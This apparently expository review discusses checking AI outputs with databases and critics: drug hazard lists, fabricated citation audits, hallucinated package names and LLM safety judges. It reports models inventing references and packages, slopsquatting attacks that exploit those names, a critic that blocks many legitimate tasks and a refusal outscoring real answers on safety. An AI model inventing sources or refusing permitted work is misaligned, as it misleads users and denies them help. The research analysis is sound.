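The herbal checks in Liu and colleagues' system use exact lookup. The program treats a prescription as a set of herbs and tests whether it contains both members of any of 22 forbidden pairs. It also checks the doses of 15 toxic herbs against their official maximums. If a prescription breaks a rule, the system blocks it and the model writes a new one. The same prescription always gets the same result, and a person can see which entry caused it.

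Liu and colleagues ran 21 small software tests of the system's safety features, in which it blocked the combination of liquorice and kansui, flagged 50 g of ephedra and stopped safflower for a pregnant patient. The tests show that the system catches hazards on its lists, but not how many hazards the lists leave out. The paper's main benchmark ended at diagnosis, before any prescription, so it gives no error rates for these checks.

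It can be hard to tell whether a check is an exact lookup or a critic using a database. In *MedConsultBench*, Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 19 language models on simulated online consultations and checked the treatments the models proposed against a knowledge base. The researchers extracted its rules from drug labels and clinical guidelines, compared them with real prescriptions and had clinicians review them. The rules cover severe interactions, gross dosing errors and drugs that are unsafe for a particular patient. A treatment plan fails if it breaks a single serious rule.

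The main text of *MedConsultBench* describes the comparison as deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same result. But the appendix lists it among the measures that a language model judges, and the published instructions are for the model to review the plan as a clinical pharmacist would. When Claude Sonnet 3.7 judged the same outputs twice, its two sets of safety scores had a correlation of 0.92, whereas an exact lookup would have given identical scores. In a test on 200 cases, agreement between the language model and clinicians had a kappa of 0.82, compared with 0.88 between the clinicians. This is good agreement for a critic, but the check is still open to the errors that critics make.

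A language model can apply a record such as "avoid in severe kidney disease" to a patient whose notes never use those words, but it can also accept a claim that the record does not support. Min and colleagues had ChatGPT check the facts in biographies written by InstructGPT. Human checkers had found that Wikipedia supported 42.5% of these facts. ChatGPT accepted 82.1% from memory and 47.6% when given passages from Wikipedia. The passages removed most of the excess, but most of ChatGPT's remaining mistakes were acceptances of unsupported facts.

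Min and colleagues also report that their best automatic methods had an error rate below 2%. This rate is the difference between the automatic and human scores for a whole set of biographies, so mistakes on individual facts can cancel out. A checker that wrongly accepts 10 facts in 100 and wrongly rejects another 10 would have an error rate of zero. But a hospital needs to know how often the check is wrong about an individual order.

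A system can limit the model's errors by having the model read the text and propose a match for each drug, while an ordinary program checks the doses and drug pairs against the database. The model can still misread an order, but once it has identified both drugs, the program will find any interaction listed in the database. A pharmacist can also inspect the matches.

Both methods can miss what an output leaves out. Min and colleagues acknowledge that a model can raise its score by stating fewer facts. In a test of *MedConsultBench* on 50 cases, a generic refusal to give medical advice scored higher for safety (0.95) than GPT-5.1 (0.91), because an answer that prescribes nothing has little chance of breaking a rule. To catch omissions, a database must also record what each illness requires, as the knowledge base built by Qiao and colleagues does. With similar records, the hospital's program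 could report that a set of orders for pneumonia contained no antibiotic.

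## What database checks have caught and missed

Databases differ between fields in how complete they are and how easily a program can match names to them. Registers of software packages (bundles of ready-made code) are complete by definition, because the usual installation command fetches only what the register lists. Registers of scholarly articles hold hundreds of millions of records but have many gaps. Several publishers compile separate lists of medicine hazards, so a pair of drugs may appear on one list and not on another.

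### Invented references in published papers

Language models sometimes cite articles that don't exist. These references usually have the right format, a plausible title and the names of real researchers, so readers rarely notice. Two large audits in 2026 searched for them by checking the references in papers against the registers.

In *Fabricated citations*, Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026) examined 2.5 million biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. They checked the 97.1 million references that carried a PubMed identifier, the number of a record in the main index of biomedical articles. A program retrieved each record and compared it with the reference. Further steps removed mismatches caused by garbled text or ordinary slips, such as a shortened title. The program then searched PubMed, Google Scholar and two other databases for the remaining references, and counted a reference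 as fabricated only if none of the four contained it.

The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, or about one in every 24,000 references checked. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference, compared with one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Three reviewers independently checked 500 entries and put the system's precision at 91%, so about 360 of the 4,046 may not be fabrications. Topaz and colleagues did not measure how many fabricated references the system missed.

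The second audit suggests that it missed most of them. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked up the titles of 111 million references from PubMed Central, a library of published biomedical articles, and from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where researchers post papers before peer review. A first search of two databases matched 95.1% of the titles, leaving about 5.4 million unmatched. Many of these were websites or other non-academic sources, or titles the program had misread. After a language model removed the non-academic sources and extracted the titles again, about 1.7 million remained, or 1.54% of the total. Zhao and colleagues then searched for these in Google Scholar.

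They measured the share of references that went unmatched before language models came into wide use and attributed only the later increase to invention, because some real references have always been impossible to match. By August 2025, this increase had reached 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025. The method estimates how many references are invented but can't identify which ones.

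The two audits found very different rates of invented references in biomedical papers. Papers in the PubMed Central sample had about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% means roughly 1,400 invented references per 10,000 papers. Topaz and colleagues found 51 per 10,000 papers at the end of 2025, about 27 times fewer. Much of the gap probably arises because they excluded the 23% of references that lacked a PubMed identifier. An invented article has no identifier of its own, so their audit could catch it only if the reference carried another article's identifier. Other causes may also contribute, such as authors citing more sources that the databases don't index.

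Even an incomplete lookup finds errors that expert readers miss. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 invented references in 53 papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had accepted after three to five experts reviewed each paper. GPTZero, a company that makes AI detection tools, found the references with an automatic search, and its staff confirmed each case. Zhao and colleagues tracked 2,241 papers with unmatched references from bioRxiv to journals, and estimated that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions.

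### False alarms from reference checkers

Earlier reviews found errors in about one in four references in medical journals, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). A program that requires every detail to match a database record will therefore flag many references to real articles.

The program can also introduce the errors itself. In *The 17% Gap*, İlter (2026) checked 5,514 references from 50 surveys of AI research, and the program failed to match 939 of them (17%). İlter attributes 737 of these failures (78.5%) to text that the program garbled when extracting it from PDF files. Another 154 had an identifier that led nowhere, although in at least 33 of these the extraction had probably cut off the end of a valid identifier. Only 48 references, less than 1% of the total, resembled nothing in the databases. İlter assigned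 these causes by how closely the text matched and did not inspect each reference, so even these 48 are only possible fabrications.

When people inspect suspicious references by hand, they confirm few as invented. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of papers on computing education, examined 464 suspicious references by hand and classified 30 as invented. The audit required clear evidence of fabrication, so some of the other 434 may also be invented, but most were probably ordinary mistakes.

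In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) compared five automatic checkers on the same references. They checked 104 references from three documents by hand and found problems in 33, including wrong authors, wrong identifiers and untraceable sources.

| Checker | Problems caught (of 33) | Problems missed | False alarms (of 71 sound references) |
|---|---|---|---|
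| RefChecker | 32 | 1 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 2 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 4 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 9 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 15 | 20 |

RefChecker missed only one problem but flagged half of the sound references. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms but missed nearly half of the problems. HalRef missed more problems than Hallucinator and also raised more false alarms. The test was small, and 26 of the 33 problems came from a single document, so the rates could be quite different on other papers.

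The results would look worse on a typical paper, where few references are invented. Suppose 4 of 1,000 references are invented, close to the rate Zhao and colleagues estimated for arXiv. RefChecker would probably flag all four, along with about 500 sound ones. An editor who had to investigate them all would soon stop using the tool. The audit by Topaz and colleagues had far fewer false alarms because a failed match only sent a reference on to the next step. But each step may also have cleared some invented references, and the number missed this way is unknown.

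### Real sources that do not support the claim

All these checks mainly test whether a source exists. *MuninAI* (2026) describes CiteTracer, a framework that treats that question separately from whether the source supports the claim. Suppose the hospital's generator writes that levofloxacin is safe with warfarin and cites a real article that reports bleeding in patients who took both. The title, authors and identifier all match, so an existence check passes the reference. This mistake is more dangerous than an invented reference, because a doctor who finds the article may not read any further.

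Some references are partly real. *Testing Our Foundations* gives an example with a real paper's title and venue, but every author is wrong. Zhao and colleagues looked only for titles that don't exist, so their method would accept it. A program that also compared the authors would catch the error, but it would flag more harmless mistakes too.

The same distinction matters in law, where invented material has already reached court filings. Searching a case database can expose a case that no court decided, but a research tool that retrieves only genuine cases can still misstate the law. It might cite a judgment that a higher court later overturned, or present the losing side's argument as the court's ruling. A program can find the first mistake by lookup if the database records later reversals. A lawyer or a critic has to find the second by reading the judgment and comparing it with the claim.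 A tool's use of a complete case database is therefore weak evidence of how often its answers are right.

### Package names that models invent

Software should be the easiest field to check, since a package can be installed from the official registry only if it is listed there. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, had 16 models write 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. They compared the package names in the code with lists from PyPI and npm, the registries for the two languages. Of 2.23 million names, 440,445 (19.7%) were missing from the lists. The rate averaged 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones.

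A register lookup catches all of these invented names unless someone has registered them. Asking a model is less reliable. When Spracklen and colleagues asked four models whether a given name was a valid Python package, three were right more than 75% of the time, and the fourth tended to call most names valid. The models also invented more names on topics that had become popular in the past year. A register can add a new package within minutes, but a model learns of it only through further training or a search. New medicines probably cause the same problem for a model that answers from memory.

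Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same requests to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. The models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names they mentioned. The best newer model was no better than the best one from 2024, but the only open-weight model in the group, DeepSeek V3.2, had caught up with the commercial ones. The models had no access to the registers, and an agent that can search a register while it writes code might invent far fewer names.

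#### False alarms despite a complete register

Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave higher rates, from 4.6% to 6.1%, because they relied on a 2025 package list and looser matching. For the revision, Churilov checked each name against the live registers, using two methods per register in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. A name counted as absent only if every check showed it was absent. The table shows the results for the 3,445 names missing from the old list.

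| Result | PyPI | npm |
|---|---|---|
| Invented when the model wrote it | 1,746 | 536 |
| Not a package name, such as part of a file path | 313 | 383 |
| Name that the register's rules forbid | 81 | 150 |
| Package that already existed | 84 | 77 |
| Module name of a real package | 54 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 21 | 0 |

About a third of the names that looked invented were something else or remained in doubt. Only 161 of these were packages missing from the old list, and most of the rest were mistakes in identifying package names.

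A database check can wrongly report correct code as using an invented package, because Python loads code by module name, which can differ from the name of the package that contains the module. For example, a programmer installs the package PyYAML but loads a module called yaml, which a check could report as invented if it looked up "yaml" as a package name. Churilov used a table of about 1,157 module names to correct such cases, so some rarer ones probably remain in the count.

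*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) found another source of false alarms. Python comes with built-in modules, such as one for mathematics, that have no entry in the register because nobody needs to install them. Counting these as invented raised the measured rate of invented packages by up to 9.4 percentage points. Churilov found no such errors among the 3,445 names, probably because the two experiments collected names differently. Djire and colleagues asked small models to list useful packages, and these lists often included built-in modules, while Churilov extracted names from code and installation commands.

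Djire and colleagues also tested requests that mentioned made-up packages. The share of invented names rose by up to 45 percentage points, and for the language Ruby it reached 81% to 95%. The models tested were small and open-weight, and larger ones may be harder to mislead. A register lookup has an advantage here because its result depends only on the name, not on the request.

### Why a registered package can still be dangerous

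A lookup shows that a package exists, but anyone with an email address can register one, and neither PyPI nor npm reviews first-time uploads. An attacker can ask popular models for code, collect the package names they invent and upload malicious packages under those names. When a model later suggests one of them, the programmer's computer installs the malicious package. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. Spracklen and colleagues point out that checking names against the registry can't stop the attack, because the invented name is already there.

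Models repeat invented names often enough to make the attack practical. Spracklen and colleagues repeated 500 requests that had produced an invented name, ten times each. In 43% of cases, the same name appeared all ten times, and in 39% it never appeared again. Churilov found 104 names that all five models had invented, so an attacker could reach users of several companies' models with a single package.

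Such registrations happen, but not often. Of the 2,282 invented names in Churilov's test, 25 (about 1%) were in the registers roughly six months later. One had carried malware, which npm removed, and two were empty. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22. Some people may have registered the names to keep attackers from using them.

The models also suggested at least 23 package names that had previously hosted malware. Thirteen were on npm, which had replaced the malicious packages with harmless placeholders. A program that checked only whether a name existed would pass all thirteen, and the programmer would install a package that did nothing. To catch them, the program would also have to look up each name in a database of malicious packages.

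Correcting a name to the closest match is risky too. Of the 104 names that all the models invented, 54 were one letter away from a registered package. PyPI has about 857,000 names and npm about 4.2 million, so nearly any short string resembles a registered name. When Churilov allowed two letter changes, 81 of the 104 matched a registered package. A program that corrected spelling this freely, as MediVerify does for medicines, would often install the wrong package.

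A company can reduce these risks by keeping its own allow-list of packages that its engineers have examined. Checking against this list rejects invented names and malicious packages that are new to the public register, but it also rejects many useful packages that nobody at the company has reviewed. The list is less complete than the register, but a package's presence on it is some evidence that the package is safe.

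### Hazard lists for medicines

A list of dangerous drug combinations is harder to complete than a register of package names like PyPI, because its publisher has to judge which pairs are dangerous enough to include. That judgement depends on the doses, the patient and how much risk the publisher thinks a doctor should accept. One publisher might list a pair as severe, another as minor, and a third might leave it out.

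Specialists can disagree even about the same patient. In *Large language models management of complex medication regimens*, Chase, Most and colleagues (2025) had four models from 2023 write medication plans for seven fictional patients in intensive care. Seven critical care pharmacists reviewed each plan and said whether it contained a life-threatening recommendation. Each GPT-3.5 plan had at least one pharmacist report such a danger, but only 19 of the 49 reviews did so, an average of fewer than three of the seven pharmacists per plan. GPT-4 had the lowest rate, with 8 reports in 49 reviews, but these concerned only three of its plans, so the pharmacists were just as divided about those. If publishers rely on small expert panels like this one, their lists will differ even when they have read the same research.

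The pharmacists' reasons for stopping drugs show that a hazard list would leave much to other checks. Across GPT-4's seven plans, the typical pharmacist stopped 1 drug because of an obvious error, 7 because the patient didn't need them, and 19 because a better choice was available. Obvious errors were more common in the other models' plans, but were still a small part of the total. A database with dose limits could have caught one model's recommendation of 250 mL of a concentrated salt solution, when the usual dose is 30 mL. A list of dangerous drug pairs would not flag a drug merely because the patient didn't need it.

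The models are three years old, so their error rates don't apply to current ones. The experiment also didn't test a database or measure how well models recognise interactions between drugs. Babu, Nehemiah and colleagues (2026) reviewed more recent evidence in *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support*. They found language models promising for checking medication safety, but not ready for routine use without a clinician's supervision.

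#### When a longer list protects less

If publishers list different hazards, a hospital might miss fewer by combining their lists. But doctors can override a warning, and they may override more of them as the number grows. Clinicians at Penda Health in Kenya, for example, at first ignored more than 35% of the most serious AI warnings.

Suppose one list produces 200 warnings a week at the hospital, and 10 of them are about combinations that would harm the patient. If doctors act on 80% of those 10, they prevent 8 injuries. Adding a second publisher's list catches 2 more harmful combinations but raises the total to 500 warnings. If the doctors, now more hurried, act on only 60% of the 12 warnings about harmful combinations, they prevent about 7 injuries, fewer than with the first list alone. In this example, the second list is worth adding only if doctors still act on more than two thirds (8/12)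 of those warnings.

A hospital can assess its warnings by recording how often doctors override them and having pharmacists judge whether a sample of the overrides was justified. The override rate alone is hard to interpret, since a high rate may mean that doctors are careless or that they are rightly dismissing false warnings.

### Completeness, matching and alert overload

A check against a complete database can still raise many false alarms. PyPI and npm list every package they offer, yet a third of Churilov's candidates were not confirmed inventions, mostly because the program had mistaken other text for a package name. In İlter's audit of references, garbled text accounted for far more failures than missing articles did. A developer with too many false alarms should therefore look at how the program reads and matches names before paying for a larger database. An electronic prescribing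 system can avoid name matching by having doctors choose each drug from a menu and storing its identifier.

A confirmed absence is decisive when the register is complete. If PyPI has no package by a certain name, the installation will fail, so a program can reject the name without human review. But a cited work missing from several databases may still be a real book chapter or report that nobody indexed, so a person should check before accusing an author of fabrication.

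Even with a complete database, a check can't catch an item that is listed but wrong for the purpose, such as a real article that contradicts the claim it is cited for, a registered package that contains malware, or an approved drug that the patient doesn't need. To catch these errors, the program needs a different kind of record, such as a list of known malware, or a reader who can compare the item with its context.

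## Critics that consult a database of facts or past cases

Critics and database checks can catch different problems, so developers sometimes let a critic search a database before it gives a verdict. Some of these databases hold facts, such as drug interactions and dose limits. Others hold past outputs that someone has judged safe or unsafe, which the critic can use as precedents.

### How much two checks should catch together

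Suppose the hospital's critic misses 20% of unsafe orders and its database check misses 30%. The checks run separately, and either one can stop an order. If their misses are independent, both checks miss 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%, of the unsafe orders. If the misses have a correlation of φ, the share is

0.2 × 0.3 + φ × √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7)

The square root is about 0.183, so with φ = 0.39 the two checks together miss 0.06 + 0.39 × 0.183, or about 13%, more than twice the 6% they would miss if their misses were independent. The value of 0.39 is only illustrative, because it comes from Kohli's test of nine language-model judges, not from a critic paired with a database.

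The real correlation could be higher or lower. A drug launched last month may be missing from both the interaction list and the critic's training data, which would make both checks miss the same orders. The correlation could be negative if the database mostly catches recorded interactions and the critic mostly catches problems that depend on the patient's notes. At best, the two checks would have no misses in common. At worst, the database would miss everything the critic misses, and 20% of unsafe orders would get through. A hospital can estimate the correlation by running both checks on the same unsafe orders. Out of 200, it should expect both checks to miss 12 if the misses are independent and about 26 if the correlation is 0.39.

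This calculation no longer holds if the critic reads the database's warnings and then makes the final decision. Suppose there are 100 unsafe orders, and the critic and the database miss orders independently. The critic alone would miss 20, and the database has a warning for 14 of those. If the critic wrongly dismisses half of the 14 warnings, 13 unsafe orders get through instead of 6. But the critic can also dismiss false warnings, such as one about a combination that the doctors have already made safe. A sensible compromise is to let the critic overrule minor warnings but not severe ones.

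To learn what each check contributes, a developer would have to test the system with neither check, with only the critic, with only the database, and with both. None of the papers on the three medical systems below reports such a test.

### Critics that retrieve medical facts

#### Hospital order sets

An order set is a ready-made group of orders for a particular situation, such as recovery from a knee replacement. Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee maintains 1,496 of them, and they go out of date as treatments change. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Order Sets With a Large Language Model–Powered Multiagent System*, describe a system that uses GPT-4o to suggest corrections. It has five agents:

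- The content critic reads the order set and looks for missing, outdated or unsuitable items.
- The search agent finds guidelines and articles in PubMed.
- The retrieval agent selects the five most relevant documents from a library of medical references and the articles that the search agent saved.
- The medication verification agent looks up each drug's class in a public database and searches the web to confirm that the drug is still on the market.
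- The summary agent turns the other agents' findings into a list of suggestions.

A manager agent decides which of the five acts next, and every agent sees what the others have written.

While developing the system, the researchers altered 45 order sets by removing one correct drug from each and adding one unrelated drug. The system suggested restoring 41 of the removed drugs and taking out 38 of the added ones, so it found 88% of the errors. But the researchers had used the same order sets to refine the agents' instructions, so the system would probably do worse on new ones. An unrelated drug is also easier to spot than a plausible drug that is wrong for the situation.

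The results were less impressive on real order sets. Three physicians rated 96 suggestions for nine order sets on a scale of one to five. They gave 54% of the suggestions at least a four for accuracy, but only 19% for usefulness and 12% for direct impact. One of the three then reviewed 639 suggestions for another 62 order sets and found 122 of them (19%) useful. All three physicians belonged to the research team, and their ratings often differed.

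The gap between accuracy and usefulness suggests a limit to what retrieved facts can establish. Medical literature can show that a suggestion is correct, but not that it belongs in a particular hospital's order set. For example, the system proposed adding a panel of blood tests to the orders for psychiatric admissions, and a reviewer couldn't tell whether this fitted the way staff used those orders.

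The physicians found no invented claims among the 96 suggestions. That might be due to the retrieved documents, the medication lookup, the critic or GPT-4o itself. Liu and colleagues did not test the system with any of its agents removed.

#### A graph of prescription risks

A critic can also check facts before they enter a database, rather than checking the advice based on them. *A multi-agent GraphRAG framework for pharmacotherapy safety verification* (Ryzhenko, Burlaka and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent extracts facts from medical texts, such as "ibuprofen increases creatinine" (creatinine is a substance in the blood that rises when the kidneys work poorly). The critic rereads the original sentence to make sure the extraction has not dropped a "not". It also rejects vague entries, such as a drug that treats "symptoms", and any relationship that is not on an approved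 list. The system quarantines doubtful facts until a person reviews them. The accepted facts form a graph that links drugs to conditions and laboratory measurements.

The system scores each drug for a patient by adding up the confidence of the facts in its favour and subtracting twice the confidence of each contraindication. In one example, ibuprofen gains 0.9 for treating headache and 0.8 for treating fever. The patient has gastritis, a contraindication with confidence 0.6, so the drug loses 1.2. It loses another 2.1 because the patient's creatinine is already high, and the final score is −1.6.

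Like an averaged rubric score, this total can hide a serious danger. A drug that treats three of the patient's conditions, each with a confidence of 0.9, would gain 2.7. Even a contraindication known with certainty would subtract only 2, leaving a score of 0.7. The system lowers a dangerous drug's rank, but Ryzhenko and colleagues acknowledge that the current version cannot exclude a drug.

They tested the extraction and the graph in separate experiments. For the extraction, five language models turned 12 short medical texts into facts, first in a single pass and then with the system's agents. The average F1 score was 0.44 in a single pass and 0.60 with the agents. This improvement was significant in the main statistical analysis but not in a more cautious one (p = 0.16). Most of the models scored close to zero on texts about risks and interactions, which are the facts a prescription check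 needs most.

In a test of the graph, Gemini 3 Flash answered 30 questions about drug safety using facts from either the graph or an ordinary document search. GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 1 by comparing them with experts' answers. The average was 0.55 with the graph and 0.44 with the document search, and the answers using the graph were better on 20 of the 30 questions. Both versions retrieved information, so the results don't show how much a database adds to a model working from memory. They also don't show whether the critic made the graph more useful, because the test didn't include a graph built without one.

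The graph covered only 13 drugs. For two questions, the program failed to identify the drug and retrieved nothing from the graph. For another, the graph lacked the biological mechanism that the question asked about. A critic that relies on a database can therefore fail because of poor name matching or gaps in the database's coverage.

#### Redesigning failed clinical trials

*ClinicalReTrial* (Xing, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that proposes changes to the plans of failed clinical trials. One agent diagnoses the failure and another writes possible changes. A third, the safety validator, is a language-model critic that rejects changes it considers unsafe. It can search a drug database, a disease database and the abstracts of medical articles. A separate prediction model then estimates the redesigned trial's chance of success, and the agents use the results to propose further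 changes.

The researchers ran the system on 60 failed trials, using GPT-4o-mini for the agents. The average predicted chance of success rose from 70.5% to 77.9%, and 34 of the trials passed the threshold for predicted success. But a trial can become more likely to succeed without becoming safer, so we can learn little about the validator from these figures. The researchers also measured the effect of removing the system's memory, its pool of promising changes and its diagnosis step, but they did not remove the validator or its databases.

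The evidence on the validator therefore consists of individual cases. Retrieval seems to have helped in two of them, both from a trial of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure, in pregnant women. The validator kept a rule excluding women with persistent asthma after the drug database returned a warning that labetalol can narrow the airways. It also rejected a proposal to diagnose high blood pressure from one severe reading, because the articles it found called for repeated measurements.

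Other cases are less reassuring. For a trial of a jaundice treatment in newborns, the highest-scoring change would have admitted babies taking medicines that can disturb the heart's rhythm. The real trial excluded these babies. Xing and colleagues state that every change passes the validator before it receives a score, so the validator presumably accepted this one. For a trial of an epilepsy drug, the system proposed comparing the drug with a control group in the same trial instead of with results from past trials. This proposal failed validation, although the company made a similar change in its successful follow-up trial. The validator therefore seems capable of both false acceptances and false rejections, but a few selected cases can't show how often either occurs.

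#### Fewer invented details without a critic or database

Systems with several agents can become more accurate even when no agent checks the output. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested such a system for recommending stroke treatment. One agent summarises the patient's notes, and another guides the model through four diagnostic steps that doctors drew from clinical guidelines. A third restricts the answer to four options: clot-dissolving drugs, surgical removal of the clot, standard medical care, or a different diagnosis.

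Across six models, the average share of cases with invented information was 33.6% for a model working alone and 20.6% with the framework. The share with an important omission fell from 38.5% to 24.5%. These large improvements are not evidence for critics or database checks, because no agent reviews the recommendation and no program looks up its claims. The guidelines supply outside knowledge, but the developers wrote it into the instructions in advance.

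Yan and colleagues also varied the parts of the framework. The four diagnostic steps raised the accuracy of treatment recommendations by about 6 percentage points compared with asking for an answer directly. The fixed options added about 4 points and the summary less than 1. Better instructions to the generator can therefore produce gains that a developer might otherwise credit to a critic. The same doubt applies to the extraction test by Ryzhenko and colleagues because it compared a whole group of agents with a single pass by one model.

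### Past cases as precedents

A hospital that cannot define "the plan suits this patient" can still keep a record of orders that its pharmacists have judged, with their reasons. When the generator orders a sleeping tablet for the 81-year-old woman, the critic could retrieve the case of a 79-year-old man whose pharmacist stopped a similar drug after he fell. The critic would then have to decide whether the cases are alike in the ways that matter. The man's case is a useful guide if he fell because he was dizzy at night, but it may not be if he slipped on ice.

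The order-set project at Vanderbilt included a small test of this idea. A separate GPT-4o judge scored the 639 suggestions for usefulness, but its agreement with the physician was barely better than chance (kappa 0.06). The researchers then added examples to its instructions from the 96 suggestions that physicians had already rated, and kappa rose to 0.41. A filter based on the new scores removed 29% of the suggestions and kept 92% of the useful ones, which raised the useful share of the list from 19% to about 25%. The physician who rated the 639 suggestions had also helped to rate the examples, so the GPT-4o judge may partly have learned one person's preferences. That would matter less to a hospital that wants a critic to apply its own pharmacists' standard.

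#### Showing past cases to the generator

In *ATHENA*, Sadhu, Pesaranghader and colleagues (2024) tested past cases and a critic, separately and together. Their agents carried out requests with simulated tools, such as a car's cruise control or a medical device. The critic, GPT-4-Turbo, reviewed each step the agent planned. If it judged a step unsafe, the agent had to reconsider, and the run ended if the agent kept repeating an unsafe step.

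The database held sequences of actions that a language model had labelled safe or unsafe, drawn from 150 earlier scenarios. For each new request, a program found the past requests closest in meaning and gave the agent one safe and one unsafe example. For instance, an agent asked to keep a safe distance from the car ahead saw a safe example, in which another agent had refused to drive at 100 mph on a busy highway, and an unsafe one, in which an agent had changed the car's speed without asking permission. The examples went to the generator, not the critic, so they served as advice before the action rather than as precedents for judging it.

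The table gives the percentage of runs that were safe and the percentage that were helpful, averaged over four models with 30 test requests each.

| Past cases shown to the agent | Safe, no critic | Safe, with critic | Helpful, no critic | Helpful, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | 75 | 56 | 25 |
| Two chosen at random | 61 | 81 | 54 | 27 |
| Two similar to the request | 71 | 85 | 59 | 33 |

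The critic alone raised the safe share of runs by 14 percentage points, similar past cases alone raised it by 10, and the two together raised it by 24, cutting the unsafe share from 39% to 15%. If each measure had removed the same proportion of unsafe runs with or without the other, 19% of runs would have remained unsafe. The two therefore seem to have prevented largely different failures, although the test is too small to be sure.

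The critic improved safety but more than halved the share of helpful runs, because its objections often kept the agent from finishing the task. Even with similar cases, no more than a third of the runs with a critic could have been both safe and helpful. Similar cases alone improved safety less, but they made the agents slightly more helpful. Sadhu and colleagues recommend using cases without the critic where helpfulness matters as much as safety.

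GPT-4-Turbo was both the critic and the evaluator that judged which runs were safe, so it may have favoured runs that followed its own advice. A check on one version of the system is fairly reassuring, because the evaluator's safety ratings agreed with those of three people (kappa 0.74) about as well as the people agreed with one another (0.76). The models are now old, and newer agents may need less help to recognise a dangerous request.

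#### Showing past cases to the judge

Luo, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *AgentAuditor*, give past cases to a judge that reads a record of an agent's behaviour and decides whether it was safe. Their method has three stages:

1. A language model tags each record with its setting, the type of risk and the way the agent behaved, such as "refused a harmful request".
2. A program groups similar records and picks the most typical one from each group, which gives a memory of about a tenth of the collection. The language model receives each chosen record with its human label and writes a step-by-step explanation of why the label is right.
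3. For a new record, the program finds the eight stored cases with the most similar content. It ranks those by how well their tags match and gives the best three to the judge, together with their explanations.

The tags help because two records can use similar words but involve different risks. For example, a hospital's records might describe two patients on the same sleeping tablet, one who has had falls and another who has trouble breathing at night.

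The table compares several judges' accuracy with and without past cases. R-Judge is an existing collection of 569 labelled records. Luo and colleagues compiled the other two collections, one about deliberate attacks on agents and the other about harm that agents cause unintentionally. They left the stored cases out of the test.

| Judge | R-Judge | Attacks | Unintended harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 81.2% → 96.1% | 72.3% → 93.2% | 67.8% → 90.9% |
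| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.0% → 94.3% | 77.2% → 92.3% | 81.5% → 87.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.8% → 94.0% | 68.7% → 89.6% | 77.0% → 86.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3% → 75.4% | 49.7% → 81.0% | 54.2% → 76.4% |

Every judge improved, most by more than 10 percentage points. With past cases, Gemini was about as accurate on R-Judge as individual human annotators, who averaged 95.7%. Small models gained a lot but did not catch up. Qwen-2.5-7B reached 75.3% on R-Judge with past cases, while ShieldAgent, a version of the same model trained specifically to judge safety, scored 81.4% without past cases.

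Past cases can also show a judge how strict to be, which is hard to put into words. Luo and colleagues labelled the borderline records about unintended harm by both a strict and a lenient standard. Without past cases, Gemini matched 68.0% of the strict labels and 82.6% of the lenient ones. When its memory contained cases labelled by the relevant standard, it matched 91.3% and 91.4%. A hospital could make its critic more cautious about frail patients by having pharmacists relabel the stored cases instead of rewriting the critic's instructions.

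Luo and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes in the stored labels reduce the method's benefit. One reason may be that the model that writes the explanations is instructed not to question the label. If a pharmacist had wrongly approved a sleeping tablet for a patient who had fallen, the model would write a plausible justification, and the critic might apply it to every similar patient. By contrast, a wrong entry in a drug interaction list affects only one pair of drugs.

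#### When no stored case is similar

Both systems rank the stored cases and use the top-ranked ones. As described, neither requires a minimum similarity, so a request unlike anything in the database still retrieves cases. The closest evidence on what happens then comes from tests with randomly chosen cases.

Luo and colleagues ran such a test on R-Judge with Gemini as the judge. In the table, "unsafe records caught" is the share of unsafe records that the judge flagged.

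| What the judge received | Accuracy | Unsafe records caught |
|---|---|---|
| Three similar cases with explanations | 96.1% | 96.3% |
| Three similar cases without explanations | 83.3% | 81.2% |
| Three random cases with explanations | 82.8% | 92.7% |
| No cases | 81.2% | 82.6% |
| No cases, but instructions to reason step by step | 77.8% | 89.6% |
| Every stored case with its explanation | 72.0% | 84.9% |

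Random cases left the judge's accuracy almost unchanged but made it flag more records as unsafe. It caught more of the unsafe records, but judging from the published scores, it also wrongly flagged about 28% of the safe ones, up from about 20% with no cases. Giving the judge every stored case was worse than giving it none. Similar cases helped very little without their explanations, so a hospital that stored its pharmacists' verdicts without their reasons might gain little.

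In the experiment by Sadhu and colleagues, the effect of random cases varied from model to model. Without a critic, random cases reduced the safe share from 58% to 50% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and from 61% to 46% for Mistral-7B, but raised it from 79% to 86% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 46% to 62% for Llama-3-70B. The experiment used only 30 requests for each model, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Still, developers can't assume that irrelevant cases are harmless.

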